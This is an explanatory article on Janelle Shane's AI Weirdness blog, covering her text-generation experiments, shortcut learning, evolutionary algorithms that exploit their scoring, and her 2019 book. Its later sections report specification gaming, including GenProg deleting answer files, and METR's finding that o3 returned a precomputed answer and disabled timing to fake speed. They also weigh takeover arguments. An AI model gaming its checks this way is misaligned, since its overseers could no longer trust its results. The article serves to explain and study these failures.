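# AI Weirdness: Janelle Shane's blog on strange machine learning failures

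## The blog's start and its experiments with small text networks, 2016 to 2018

AI Weirdness is a popular-science blog about the mistakes that machine learning systems make. Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, has written it since 2016. A machine learning program learns a task from examples or by trial and error, instead of following steps that a programmer wrote down. In a typical post, Shane gives such a program an unlikely job, such as naming paint colours, then prints the oddest results and explains how they came about. The blog first found a general audience. People who work on AI safety later used some of its examples, because they also study programs that do something other than what their makers wanted.

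Shane works on lasers rather than AI in her day job and has a doctorate in electrical engineering, according to UC San Diego's *When Artificial Intelligence is Funny* (2017), a profile of her as a former student. Her interest in AI goes back to 2002, when she was about to start at Michigan State University and attended a lecture there by Eric Goodman on evolutionary algorithms, search methods that keep and mutate whichever candidates score best on some measure. She retold two stories from the lecture in Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, a 2020 interview. In one, an algorithm designed a car bumper that crumpled well in a crash but looked unlike anything a person would draw, and its makers weren't sure why it worked. In the other, chemists wanted to find the lowest-energy arrangement of a molecule's atoms. The algorithm had no rule against two atoms occupying the same place, so it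 put all of them at a single point.

Shane's second inspiration was Tom Brewe, who had trained a neural network on cookbook recipes and put the results online. She found them hilarious and soon read them all. "The only way to get more was to make more," she explained in Gizmodo's *The First AI-Generated Paint Names Include ‘Homestar Brown’ and ‘Stanky Bean’*. She published her own generated recipes on 29 February 2016 in AI Weirdness' *The Silicon Gourmet*. There she told readers that she wasn't a neural network researcher, but that free software had made it a good time to try.

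The blog is older than that post. Shane started it on Tumblr as a graduate student, under the name Lewisandquark, and was still linking to her earlier posts there in mid-2017. By mid-2018, links on AI Weirdness went to the blog's own domain. Tumblr seems to have kept hosting the blog, because the addresses included Tumblr's long post numbers until at least late 2020. A post from October 2021 has no such number in its address, so the blog probably moved between those dates to Ghost, a publishing platform that now lists it in its directory.

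The email newsletter is harder to date. AI Weirdness' *SkyKnit* (2018), posted that April, mentions "bonus material this week" and offers new posts by email, though Shane may have added the offer later. Reletter's *AI Weirdness* shows that the newsletter included issues for paying subscribers by the time she was writing about GPT-3, a text model that OpenAI released in 2020.

### How char-rnn writes

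A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights rather than hand-written rules. The weights start out random, and training runs the program on many examples, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the answer. Shane used char-rnn, a small open-source network that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in May 2015 with an essay that went viral, as Thomas (2025) recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*. The program dates from the last years before the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

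char-rnn writes one character at a time. It turns each character into a list of numbers, all of them zero except for a single one that marks which character it is. It also keeps a second list of numbers, the hidden state, which serves as its memory. At every character it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the character it has just read. In the simplest version, which Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, sets out before turning to a more elaborate one, the update is

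$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{xh}x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current character, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, the two $W$s are tables of weights, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. A third table of weights turns the new hidden state into a score for each character that could come next, and the scores are converted into probabilities.

Karpathy's example is a network with an alphabet of four letters that has to learn the word "hello". Before training, when given "h", it scores "o" at 4.1, "e" at 2.2, "h" at 1.0 and "l" at −3.0. The correct next letter is "e", so training adjusts the weights to raise the score for "e" slightly (to 2.3, say) and lower the others slightly, and repeats this many times. The network needs its hidden state because the current letter isn't always enough to predict the next one. In "hello", the first "l" is followed by another "l" and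 the second by "o".

To produce text, the trained program draws a character at random according to the probabilities, feeds it back in as the next input, and draws again. A setting called temperature, which Shane describes to her readers as creativity, controls how often the draw lands on something unlikely. If $z_i$ is the score of character $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of that character is

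$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

For example, if three characters have made-up scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at $T=1$ are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T=0.5$ they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the highest-scoring character is chosen nearly nine times in ten. At $T=2$ they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the lowest-scoring character is chosen almost one time in five.

Very low and very high temperatures both give poor prose. Karpathy trained a network on the essays of the startup investor Paul Graham and set the temperature almost to zero, and it kept repeating the phrase "they were all the same thing that was a startup". High temperatures cause spelling mistakes, which accumulate quickly because the program makes a new random draw for every letter. If each draw had a 5% chance of spoiling the word (again an invented figure), a twelve-letter name would be free of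 errors only about 54% of the time.

### Recipes: plenty of data, too little memory

Shane's first dataset was large for a hobby project, with about 30,000 recipes, or 30 megabytes of text, according to the early posts on AI Weirdness. She trained the network on a 2010 MacBook Pro and printed samples from several stages. After a few tens of training steps, it produced jumbled letters, mostly in lower case and with plenty of line breaks. Later it wrote lists of ingredients that ran on for pages and never reached the cooking instructions. A more advanced version reached the instructions, but began them with baking and called for "1 cubed chopped whipped cream". The best version's instructions were to brown the meat first, cover the dish with plastic wrap before chilling it, and serve it at the end.

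Even that version couldn't produce recipes that kept to one dish. One recipe has pears in its title, lists neither pears nor salmon among its ingredients, and starts its instructions with browning salmon. Shane wrote on AI Weirdness that the network could take in only 65 characters at a time, so the title had dropped out of its memory before the instructions began. The 65 characters are presumably how far back training traces an error's causes (Karpathy used 100 for the Graham essays). If so, training would never correct the connection between a title and a step several hundred characters later, however many recipes the network processed. In *It's time for Cooking With Neural Networks!* (AI Weirdness, 2018), Shane returned to recipes with another program, textgenrnn, whose default memory was 40 characters, and collected a new batch of bad ones.

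### Paint colours: enough memory, too little data

Paint colour names are so short that char-rnn's memory hardly matters. For the May 2017 post *New paint colors invented by neural network*, Shane gave the network a list of about 7,700 colours from the paint company Sherwin-Williams. Each name came with its RGB value, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue in the colour. The network had to invent both the colour and the name. Shane checked its progress by sampling it at several points during training with the creativity setting at its lowest, where the output keeps to what the network has learned most firmly.

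By the first checkpoint, the numbers were valid colours. The names seemed to be attempts at brown, blue and gray; UC San Diego's profile gives "Caae Brae" and "Saae Ble" as early examples. By the second, the network could spell "green" and "gray" but attached them to the wrong colours. Near the end of training, it matched a few basic words, such as white, red and grey, to roughly the right shade, though not reliably. Shane concluded from the output as a whole that the network tended strongly toward brown, beige and grey, and that it produced terrible paint names.

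The network learned to produce valid colours first because they were the easiest part of the task. An RGB value is three whole numbers from 0 to 255, and every line of the list follows that pattern. Any such triple is a real colour, so none of the nearly 17 million combinations is wrong. Names are much harder because English speakers accept few strings of letters as words, and many of the words in a paint catalogue appear only once or twice. Matching the name to the colour is harder still, since the network must link particular letters to particular digits, and some paint names, such as "Tradewind", don't indicate a colour. Karpathy had seen the same order of learning in a network he trained on Wikipedia's source text. It opened and closed formatting tags correctly around invented dates and page numbers.

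In a follow-up on AI Weirdness, Shane reported that some of the awful results came from her setting the temperature rather high. When she turned it down slightly, the names fitted the colours better, and the colours shifted gradually from greens to browns to blues, as they must have done in the original list. Readers had suggested that RGB was the problem, because it matches human colour vision poorly. She tried two other ways of writing a colour as three numbers, HSV (hue, saturation and value) and LAB (lightness, green against red, blue against yellow), and saw no great difference. If anything, RGB reproduced the gradients best.

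A new dataset did help. A reader had added colours from other paint companies and from a big survey by the webcomic xkcd, and had put all the names in lower case so that the network needn't learn every letter twice. Nearly every name was now a plausible match for its colour. Shane credited "more data". This is probably right, but the experiment can't quite establish it, because the reader had also changed the capitals and the kind of name. A commenter at Language Log, a linguistics blog, had pointed out that paint namers seem to avoid basic colour words. Survey volunteers may be readier to call a green "green", which would make their names easier to match whatever the size of the list.

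Other commenters on Language Log's *The unreasonable hilarity of recurrent neural networks* (2017) doubted the original result. One asked where all the scatological words could have come from. Another, Keith, suspected that the network had a dictionary or some other text besides the paint list, and noted that even a megabyte of training text is very small according to the instructions for *char-rnn*. The paint list was indeed smaller than that, since 7,700 colours at perhaps 25 characters a line come to about a fifth of a megabyte.

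But a character-level network doesn't need to have seen a word in order to write it. Keith was puzzled by "Snowbonk" because the sequence "onk" didn't appear in the list. The network only has to learn that "n" is likely after "o" and that "k" can follow "n", and any list containing "stone" and "pink" has examples of both. Keith partly suggested this himself. Such inventions are more common with a small dataset, because the network learns which letters go together long before it reliably learns whole words. A high temperature also makes them more common. To explain the rude words, the linguist Mark Liberman replied that Shane had probably generated a much larger set and picked the funniest. He also linked to the paint list and the software so that doubters could try to repeat the experiment.

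### Guinea pigs, pickup lines and knitting

A month later Shane got good results from a list less than a tenth as long. The Portland Guinea Pig Rescue, which often takes in many unnamed animals at once, sent her more than 600 names and asked for new ones. AI Weirdness' *Neural networks can name guinea pigs* (2017) includes Fuzzable, Splanky and Hanger Dan, along with failures such as "Bho8otteeddeeceul". The task was easier because a guinea pig's name doesn't have to be a real word. But with so little data, the network can simply memorise the list. Shane explained in Gizmodo's *This is What Happens When You Teach an AI to Name Guinea* that too tight a fit copied names verbatim, while too loose a fit produced names that no longer sounded like guinea pigs.

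Shane had tried generating pickup lines that April. Collecting examples was unpleasant because most of those she found online were obscene, aggressive or insulting, and she began to regret the project. The network learned the general form of a pickup line but not how to make the joke. In one example from Inquirer's *Pick up lines from a neural network, more miss than hit*, the speaker has to hand over a book "because you're the only thing in your eyes", with the "because" in the right place but no pun after it. A pun depends on a word having two meanings, and a few pages of pickup lines give a network very little text from which to learn even one. The same experiment produced "You look like a thing and I love you", which Shane's editor later chose as the title of her 2019 book.

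Memory was a problem again with knitting patterns, which leave less room for error because their stitch counts have to add up. Members of the knitting site Ravelry helped Shane gather 500 patterns, and another 4,728 came from a collection of stitch charts. She trained a couple of networks on them and called the networks collectively SkyKnit. According to AI Weirdness, the row numbers were fairly reliable up to about 22 and then became random largish numbers. This would be expected if the networks had memorized the order of the row numbers instead of learning to count, since every pattern has a row 2 and presumably far fewer have a row 40. The stitch counts were worse. A line could end with a total of twelve stitches when it contained a different number, and most patterns would have unravelled or grown long tentacles if knitted exactly as written.

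The knitters repaired the patterns before making them. One treated a pattern as if it had been written by "an elderly relative who doesn't speak much English". Another looked online for "pbk", a stitch SkyKnit had made up, and settled on "place bead and knit". Knitters fixed the same pattern in different ways and ended up with objects that looked nothing alike, so the photographs in the post reflect the knitters' choices at least as much as the networks' output.

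### The press, and what readers didn't see

Shane's experiments had some press coverage before the paint colours, which UC San Diego's profile describes as the work that first got her attention. Boing Boing (2017) ran her recipes on 5 April, and Engadget's *This neural network generates weird and adorable pickup lines* (2017) followed five days later. The paint colours were still popular, and Gizmodo put one of them, "Stanky Bean", in a headline. By September, the university listed Wired and The Atlantic among the outlets that had covered her experiments, and the pickup lines had become a question on a quiz show on NPR, the American public radio network. Shane said the fame helped her get datasets that had been harder to obtain.

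Liberman had guessed correctly that Shane picked which outputs to publish. She later told Neely-Cohen, who interviewed her for the magazine The Believer, that she shows perhaps one output in a hundred and orders those carefully, because a raw list is boring. At that rate, a post with twenty names would be drawn from about two thousand. She didn't edit the names. She told Gizmodo that she was tempted to correct the spelling when the network had almost written a word, but that this took the fun out of it.

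Every name is genuine, but the list misleads anyone who takes it as a fair sample. A reader who knew only "Turdly" and "Stanky Bean" might think the network had a sense of humour, when it actually tended to produce brown, beige and grey. Such a list also doesn't show how often or how badly the network failed. The checkpoint samples are better evidence of what it had learned, because Shane took them for that purpose and at the lowest temperature. Her follow-up post also printed stretches of raw output before its "Hall of Fame", so readers can compare the two.

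Selection of this kind also made real output easier to confuse with jokes that people had written in its style. In June 2018 the comedy writer Keaton Patti tweeted a page of an Olive Garden commercial, supposedly written by a bot that had watched more than 1,000 hours of Olive Garden commercials. Shane explained how such pieces differ from what a network writes, and the American Mathematical Society's *Return of the Bots* (2018) reported one of her reasons. Scripts, like recipes, are very hard for these networks because their memory is so short. A commercial that keeps the same diners at the same table to the bottom of the page was therefore almost certainly written by a person.

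## Mislabelled sheep and cheating robots: the 2018 posts on solving the wrong problem

The networks in Shane's early posts failed because they had too little memory or training data. In spring 2018 she wrote two posts about programs that failed in another way. These programs did well on the task as their makers had set it up, but solved a different problem from the one their makers had in mind.

"Do neural nets dream of electric sheep?" came out on 2 March. Shane had been giving photographs to Microsoft Azure's computer vision service, which returns a caption and a list of tags for each picture. It tagged sheep on green hillsides where there weren't any. Shane wrote that she had zoomed in on one picture and inspected every speck. Another picture was taken near some sheep, but none were in the frame. The service also tagged that picture "rainbow", which Shane attributed to the wet weather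 in it.

She then asked on Twitter for pictures of sheep outside fields, and her request became the title of a post on the forum MetaFilter, Lexica's *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?* (2018). Azure labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep on leashes or in someone's arms as dogs, and sheep painted orange as flowers. It sometimes labelled sheep in water as birds or polar bears, and it labelled goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes. Azure was already notorious for finding giraffes everywhere, and rumour had it that its training data contained too many of them. Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018) reprinted her post four days later.

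Shane used two programs, and in the post she seldom said which had produced which label. Azure mislabelled the empty fields, but many of the cat and dog labels may have come from NeuralTalk2, the captioning program she mostly used for the Twitter thread.

### How a hillside becomes a sheep

Shane explains that people had labelled the training pictures by hand, and many of the pictures of grassy hills had sheep in them. The network had to infer what the label referred to, and it learned to associate it with "a sort of treeless grassiness" instead of the animal. If, for example, 900 of 1,000 training pictures of green hillsides contain sheep, a network that answers "sheep" to every hillside is right for 90% of them. Grass is also easier to detect, since it may fill half the frame while the sheep are a few pale dots.

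Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the stars and moons, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to go by position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would have worked on the training pictures too, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data showed which of these rules the researchers wanted.

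An ordinary test doesn't catch the problem. Developers usually split one collection of pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so any link between hillsides and sheep appears in both. The shortcut only shows up on pictures that differ systematically from the training data, such as the ones Shane and her followers had supplied of grass without sheep and sheep without grass.

Their tests were informal, which limits what one can conclude from them. A single empty hillside tagged "sheep" proves that the program can produce the tag when there is no sheep. Shane wrote that this happened every time with landscapes of that type, but she didn't say how many pictures that was. The Twitter thread can't be used to estimate an error rate either, because she had asked for unusual photographs. It also doesn't isolate the cause. A sheep in someone's arms has a different background from a sheep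 in a field, but it is also closer to the camera, in a different pose and partly hidden. Any of these differences could lead the program to call it a "dog". Painting a sheep orange needn't change the background.

A controlled study, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), followed that July. It used pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave outdoors to photograph passing animals. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and it fires automatically, so no photographer chooses the shot. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those locations and from nine others. Not counting empty frames, the network named the wrong animal in 19% of pictures from the familiar locations and 41% of pictures from the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both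 groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

They also trained and tested a network on pictures cropped to the animal. Its error rate was 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. Cropping removed more than half of the errors, which suggests that much of the difficulty was finding the animal in its surroundings. But the error rate still more than doubled at new locations, so a misleading background can't be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also vary between locations, and a rectangular crop still includes some of the background.

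Surroundings also affected recognition in other tests. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) found that the accuracy of three well-known networks rose by roughly 20 to 30% when they were given only the object instead of the entire scene. Image generators can also confuse an animal with its landscape. In August 2018 Shane asked one for "a sheep", and the picture she posted on AI Weirdness showed a sheep and wool all over the ground.

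Newer programs still report things that aren't in the picture. In an example from *YARD* (2026), an image-description model correctly reports a flock of sheep, but adds people watching from a nearby bush. The cause may be different here, since such models also learn from a great deal of text. The model may add people because descriptions of similar scenes often mention them.

Geirhos and colleagues cited Shane's post in the April 2020 preprint of their paper, but opened with an example from Beery and colleagues, a network that failed to recognise cows away from grass. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that November opened with the sheep instead, and its first figure included a picture adapted, with permission, from AI Weirdness. The same figure includes a network that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. It had partly learned to recognise the hospital, for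 instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. For the general claim that networks rely on context, Geirhos and colleagues cite Beery and colleagues and several other studies. They use the sheep only as an illustration, since the example is too weak as evidence to support much more.

### Breeding for a score

Shane published "When algorithms surprise us" on 13 April 2018, six weeks after her sheep post. She first recalled the grass, then described programs that had found strange ways to succeed. Most of her examples came from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a paper from that March which she recommended to her readers. Its organisers had asked researchers on several mailing lists for stories about surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions.

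One of the 32 seems to be a story Shane already knew from the 2002 lecture at Michigan State, about the algorithm that put all of a molecule's atoms at one point. William Punch, who worked there, had been helping physicists look for low-energy arrangements of carbon. The physicists corrected their model to stop atoms from overlapping, but the algorithm then produced another excellent result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

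An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, such as random bodies made of blocks, and scores each one with a fitness function. It copies the highest-scoring candidates, makes small random changes to the copies, scores them again, and repeats this for many generations. To evolve a walking robot, a researcher might score each candidate by how far it travels before it falls. The algorithm has no other information about what the researcher wants, so it keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not the result looks like walking.

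In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could move across land. His fitness function was their average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to go further. A rough calculation shows why falling scored well. If a stiff, uniform tower topples without slipping, its centre moves sideways by half its height. A tower 30 metres tall averages 1.5 metres per second over the ten seconds, about walking pace, without using any joints. Every extra block adds a little to the score, whereas a leg is probably useless until several joints move in the right order. Sims fixed the problem by letting the creatures settle before he started measuring. Shane's version is accurate but leaves out Sims's name, the date and the fix.

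Peter Krcah's creatures, from 2008, had to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most results were sensible, with creatures about 15 cm tall jumping about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower scored well by standing still. So he changed the measure to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the next creatures, which had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, scored nearly ten times as well. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, including the block being measured, high into the air.

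Shane told this story differently. In her account, the original measure was the height of the tallest block, and the robots generally evolved to be very tall. Lehman and colleagues wrote that the measure used the centre of gravity and that the robots occasionally evolved into towers. Shane also described the second solution as a skinny leg kicked up in "a sort of robot can-can", which is a funnier picture than the real one, in which the whole body turned over. The point of the story still holds, because both measures failed to capture jumping.

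The landing controller comes from Robert Feldt's work in 1997. An aircraft landing on a carrier catches a cable attached to two drums, and pressure on the drums slows the plane. Feldt wanted software to adjust the pressure so that the plane stopped quickly but safely, so his simulation gave good scores for low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. He expected a good solution to take many generations, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

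Feldt couldn't find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. A computer often stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and a number that is too big for it can roll over to zero, as a mileage counter does. With 16 bits, for example, the largest whole number is 65,535, and adding 1 gives 0. The evolved controllers applied an enormous force, which the simulator sometimes recorded as zero. Shane wrote that the force would "overflow the program's memory" and register as very small. Her wording is loose, since the force only overflowed the space for one number, but she described the loophole correctly. She also spelled out that a real pilot would have died.

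Her account of the program repairer is further from the source. GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that tries to fix bugs in other programs. In one experiment, candidate programs scored higher the closer their output came to the correct output, which the experimenters kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although they were visibly still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran, and without them the scoring code gave every candidate full marks.

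According to Shane, the algorithm "found where the answers were stored and deleted them" to get a perfect score. An evolutionary algorithm makes changes without foresight, so it couldn't have planned this. Most of the programs with perfect scores hadn't deleted anything, but once the files were missing, the fitness function could no longer distinguish good programs from bad ones.

### Whose examples were they?

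AI safety researchers were already collecting such stories. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published a list of them in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) on 2 April, eleven days before Shane's post. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) later defined the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". By then the list had about 60 examples.

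An April 2024 copy of the list *Specification Gaming Examples* credits four entries to "Lehman et al, 2018 / Janelle Shane". Two are Sims's falling towers and Krcah's pole vaulters. In the third, also by Sims, a bug in the collision code let creatures fly by knocking two parts of their bodies together. In the fourth, a 2013 experiment by Cheney and colleagues, soft robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulator calculate their motion in longer time steps. The robots could then sink into the floor between steps, and the simulator gave them extra energy when it pushed them out.

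Shane passed on the four stories but didn't discover any of them, and all the links in those credits lead to Lehman and colleagues' paper. She had also written about the landing controller and the deleted files, but the credits for those don't include her. In a March 2026 copy of her own web page, at Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, Krakovna thanks Joel Lehman and four other people by name, along with "many others", but doesn't name Shane. The entry on soft robots links to a picture hosted on Twitter, so some of the examples may have reached the list through Shane's tweets.

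She passed them on to readers who would probably never have opened the paper, and the humour helped. The list has spread in a similar way. In spring 2026, University of Illinois course slides on reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, referred students to "an entertaining list" in a Google spreadsheet, presumably Krakovna's.

The usual words for these failures are misleading, and Shane wasn't the only one to use them. A reader commented under Krakovna's post that words like "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user wants and decides to ignore it. None of these evolved creatures had any representation of what Sims or Krcah wanted; they had only been selected according to a numerical score.

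### Cake

Shane ended the April post by warning programmers to be very careful that their algorithms solve the intended problem. She wrote that machine learning will probably find an easier route if there is one. She joked that killing all humans is really hard, so if baking an unbelievably delicious cake also solves the problem and is easier, "machine learning will go with cake."

Her premise about easy routes is well supported. Geirhos and colleagues go further, writing that deep networks always learn the easiest possible solution, although it takes work to find out which solutions are easy. For an evolutionary algorithm, "easy" can mean that a large share of the possible designs work. Lehman and colleagues describe how the researchers Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution steers with slight turns and needs finely balanced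 settings. Many more settings make the robot spin its way to the light, so many of the robots spun. By this measure, killing everyone is extremely hard, because hardly any random change to a tower of blocks would be a step towards it.

But an easy solution can still be harmful, as some of Shane's own examples show. The controller that would have crushed the pilot appeared almost immediately, well before any that landed the plane properly. Deleting the answer files was easier than repairing the program. A harmful solution is at a disadvantage only if the designer's score counts the harm, and neither of these scores did. Many bad outcomes fall short of human extinction, and most of them are far easier to bring about. Shane's sentence begins with "if", and she gave no reason to expect that the easiest solution will usually be as harmless as a cake.

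How hard a solution is to find also depends on the algorithm searching for it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, and so end up further from what the designer wanted. They also answer the objection that real life has no simulator bugs to exploit. The designers of a traffic management program, for instance, might never have considered that the road network's own software could have security holes, which a capable enough program could find and use. Designers can close a loophole once they notice it, and for GenProg this eventually worked every time. The physicists with the carbon atoms closed one loophole and got another, and since late 2024 language models have been finding loopholes in much more carefully written tests.

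## The 2019 book and TED talk, and the argument that AI is not smart enough

Shane had been working on a book since 2017 when she wrote the 2018 posts. AI was changing so fast that she had to think about what would still be true when people read it. She told Gizmodo in *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil*, an interview from the month the book was published, that she looked for behaviour that hadn't changed since the early days of the research. For instance, simulated robots grew tall and fell over in the 1990s, and recent ones still did.

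*You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, named after an AI-generated pickup line, came out on 5 November 2019. It introduces machine learning to readers who have never programmed, and Shane illustrates it with her own cartoons. She begins with a neural network that learns to tell knock-knock jokes. Early on, it does a little better than chance by guessing only "k" and spaces, and it soon gets the two opening lines right. For a while, its punchlines are long strings of "ooo" because the training data includes a joke about a cow with no lips. It eventually makes one pun that works, which Shane attributes mostly to luck.

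Later chapters cover short memory, robots that cheat at walking and biased hiring software, according to a Physics World review (2020). Shane also covers transfer learning, in which a developer retrains a network that has already learned a related task. One network learned to name heavy metal bands and then, after retraining, ice cream flavors, including "Necrostar with Chocolate Person".

Shane sets out five principles of AI weirdness in the introduction, which Outlook Business reprints in *The Weird World of AI*. The first is that the danger of AI "is not that it's too smart but that it's not ...". The second is that "AI has the approximate brainpower of a worm", and the third is that it "does not really understand the problem you want it to solve". The fourth is that AI "will do exactly what you tell it to", or will at least "try its best", and the fifth is that it "will take the path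 of least resistance".

### Cases from outside the blog

Many of the book's examples didn't come from Shane's own experiments. In 1997, some programmers wrote programs to play tic-tac-toe against each other on an infinitely large board. One of them let a program evolve its own strategy, and it suddenly began to win every game by placing its mark extremely far away. The opposing programs ran out of memory trying to represent a board big enough to include that square and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. A board stretching a million squares in each direction from the centre, for example, has about four trillion squares.

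In another case, a Stanford University team trained a program to tell skin cancer from healthy skin. Many of the tumours in the training pictures had a ruler next to them for scale, so the program learned to detect rulers instead.

Shane then imagines a startup whose software picks job candidates from short video interviews, and lists four warning signs. The problem may be too hard, since even people struggle to tell an excited candidate from a good actor. The startup may also have misunderstood the problem, because the software learns to find candidates who resemble those that hiring managers liked in the past, who may not be the best. The data may allow shortcuts, such as preferring white men or anyone filmed with a particular camera. And if the managers' past decisions were flawed, software that imitates them perfectly will repeat the flaws. Shane writes that, with careful work, such software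 could be measurably less biased than human managers, but without published figures she would assume that the bias is still there.

The most serious case is a fatal crash in 2016, which she also used in her TED talk. A Tesla was running on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, when a truck crossed in front of it, and the car didn't brake. According to Shane, the driver was using Autopilot on city streets, although Tesla had designed it for highways. She thought the program had learned to recognise trucks from behind and had probably mistaken the side of this one for a road sign.

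The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a somewhat different account. The crash happened on US Highway 27A in Florida, where the truck was turning left across the car's lanes. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the inattention of the car's driver, who had relied too much on the automation. It also found that the system "was not designed to, and could not" identify a crossing truck, as reported in ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation led to fatal Tesla crash*. So Shane got the type of road wrong, and her explanation in terms of training data may be wrong too. But the findings fit her wider argument, because the driver had trusted the system in a situation it couldn't handle.

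### The TED talk

Shane gave the ten-minute talk in April 2019, about seven months before the book came out. Amara's *The danger of AI is weirder than you think* has a full transcript. Shane starts with a network trained on more than 1,600 ice cream flavours, which coders at Kealing Middle School had collected. It produced "Pumpkin Trash Break" and "Strawberry Cream Disease". She asks whether the AI is trying to kill us, or whether it is trying to do what we asked and there was a problem.

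Shane next describes the falling tower, and then an experiment by the AI researcher David Ha, who let a program design a robot's legs for an obstacle course. He had to limit their size strictly, because otherwise the robot got to the end without really walking. Shane then turns to image recognition. Researchers checked which part of a picture a network was using to identify a tench, a kind of fish, and found that it was using human fingers. People catch tench as trophies, so many of the training pictures showed someone holding one up.

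Her last examples had already affected people. Amazon gave up on a program for sorting résumés after finding that it marked down applicants who had gone to women's colleges or had the word "women" in their résumés, which it had learned to do from the company's past hiring. Facebook and YouTube used programs that recommended whatever would get more clicks and views, and sometimes promoted conspiracy theories or bigotry.

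Shane argues that the danger of AI is "that it's going to do exactly what we ask it to do", not that it will rebel. She says people therefore have to learn what AI can do and how to set it the right problem. TED posted the talk on YouTube on 13 November 2019, and Glasp's summary of the video, *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, lists 2.8 million views.

### What the argument assumes

In both the book and the talk, Shane argued that AI systems in 2019 could do only narrow tasks and understood very little about the world. They pursued the goals they were given, or imitated the data, without understanding what people had meant. To rebel, they would need a humanlike understanding that she didn't expect them to have for the foreseeable future. She cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overcrowding on Mars. She argued that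 the danger came from people giving these systems badly chosen problems or biased data and then trusting the results.

This combines two weaknesses that can occur separately: incompetence and an objective that differs from what the designer wanted. Physics World's reviewer repeated that algorithms are about as bright as an earthworm, but wrote that their most serious problem was their tendency to behave in ways their creators never intended, rather than stupidity.

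Shane illustrates the same point with a hypothetical case. A simulated AI has to keep people out of a dangerous hallway during a fire, and it finds that the best strategy is to kill everyone so that nobody can go in. It has solved the problem exactly as stated, without rebelling. A more intelligent system with the same objective could do the same thing, probably more effectively.

### The worm, seven years later

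Shane meant the worm as a rough comparison. In the talk, she put AI at the level of an earthworm, or at most a honeybee, and probably below either. In Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019), a radio interview, she explained that the narrower the problem, the smarter an AI seems. Programs could astonish the best human players at chess and Go, but folding laundry was much harder for AI. Asked about AI that would surpass people and take over, she agreed with researchers who didn't expect it "in our lifetimes", and added that it probably wouldn't even be close.

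The comparison no longer describes the leading systems. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, the year of Shane's book. The new proof covers every dimension. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about how little room is needed to turn a needle around, which human mathematicians had proved only up to three dimensions, in 2025. The day after the models found the proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

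Current AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, can also complete some tasks that would take people weeks, according to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do and whether they are safe. This helps answer the possible objection that AI's success in mathematics, a fairly narrow field, is like its success in chess on a larger scale.

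Shane dismissed a takeover mainly because she compared AI to a worm. Such systems, she wrote, lacked the necessary understanding. Without that premise, her argument gives little reason to rule out a takeover, though this doesn't show that one is likely.

### Reward hacking

Her premise about objectives has held up much better. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes its tests of OpenAI's o3 model on programming and research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a small program that ran as fast as possible on a graphics chip. The scoring code had already calculated the correct answer to check the result against. o3's program found this answer, returned it, and disabled a step that the timing depended on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

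METR found this kind of cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, or at least about 30% of runs, possibly because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks were also harder. People who did METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

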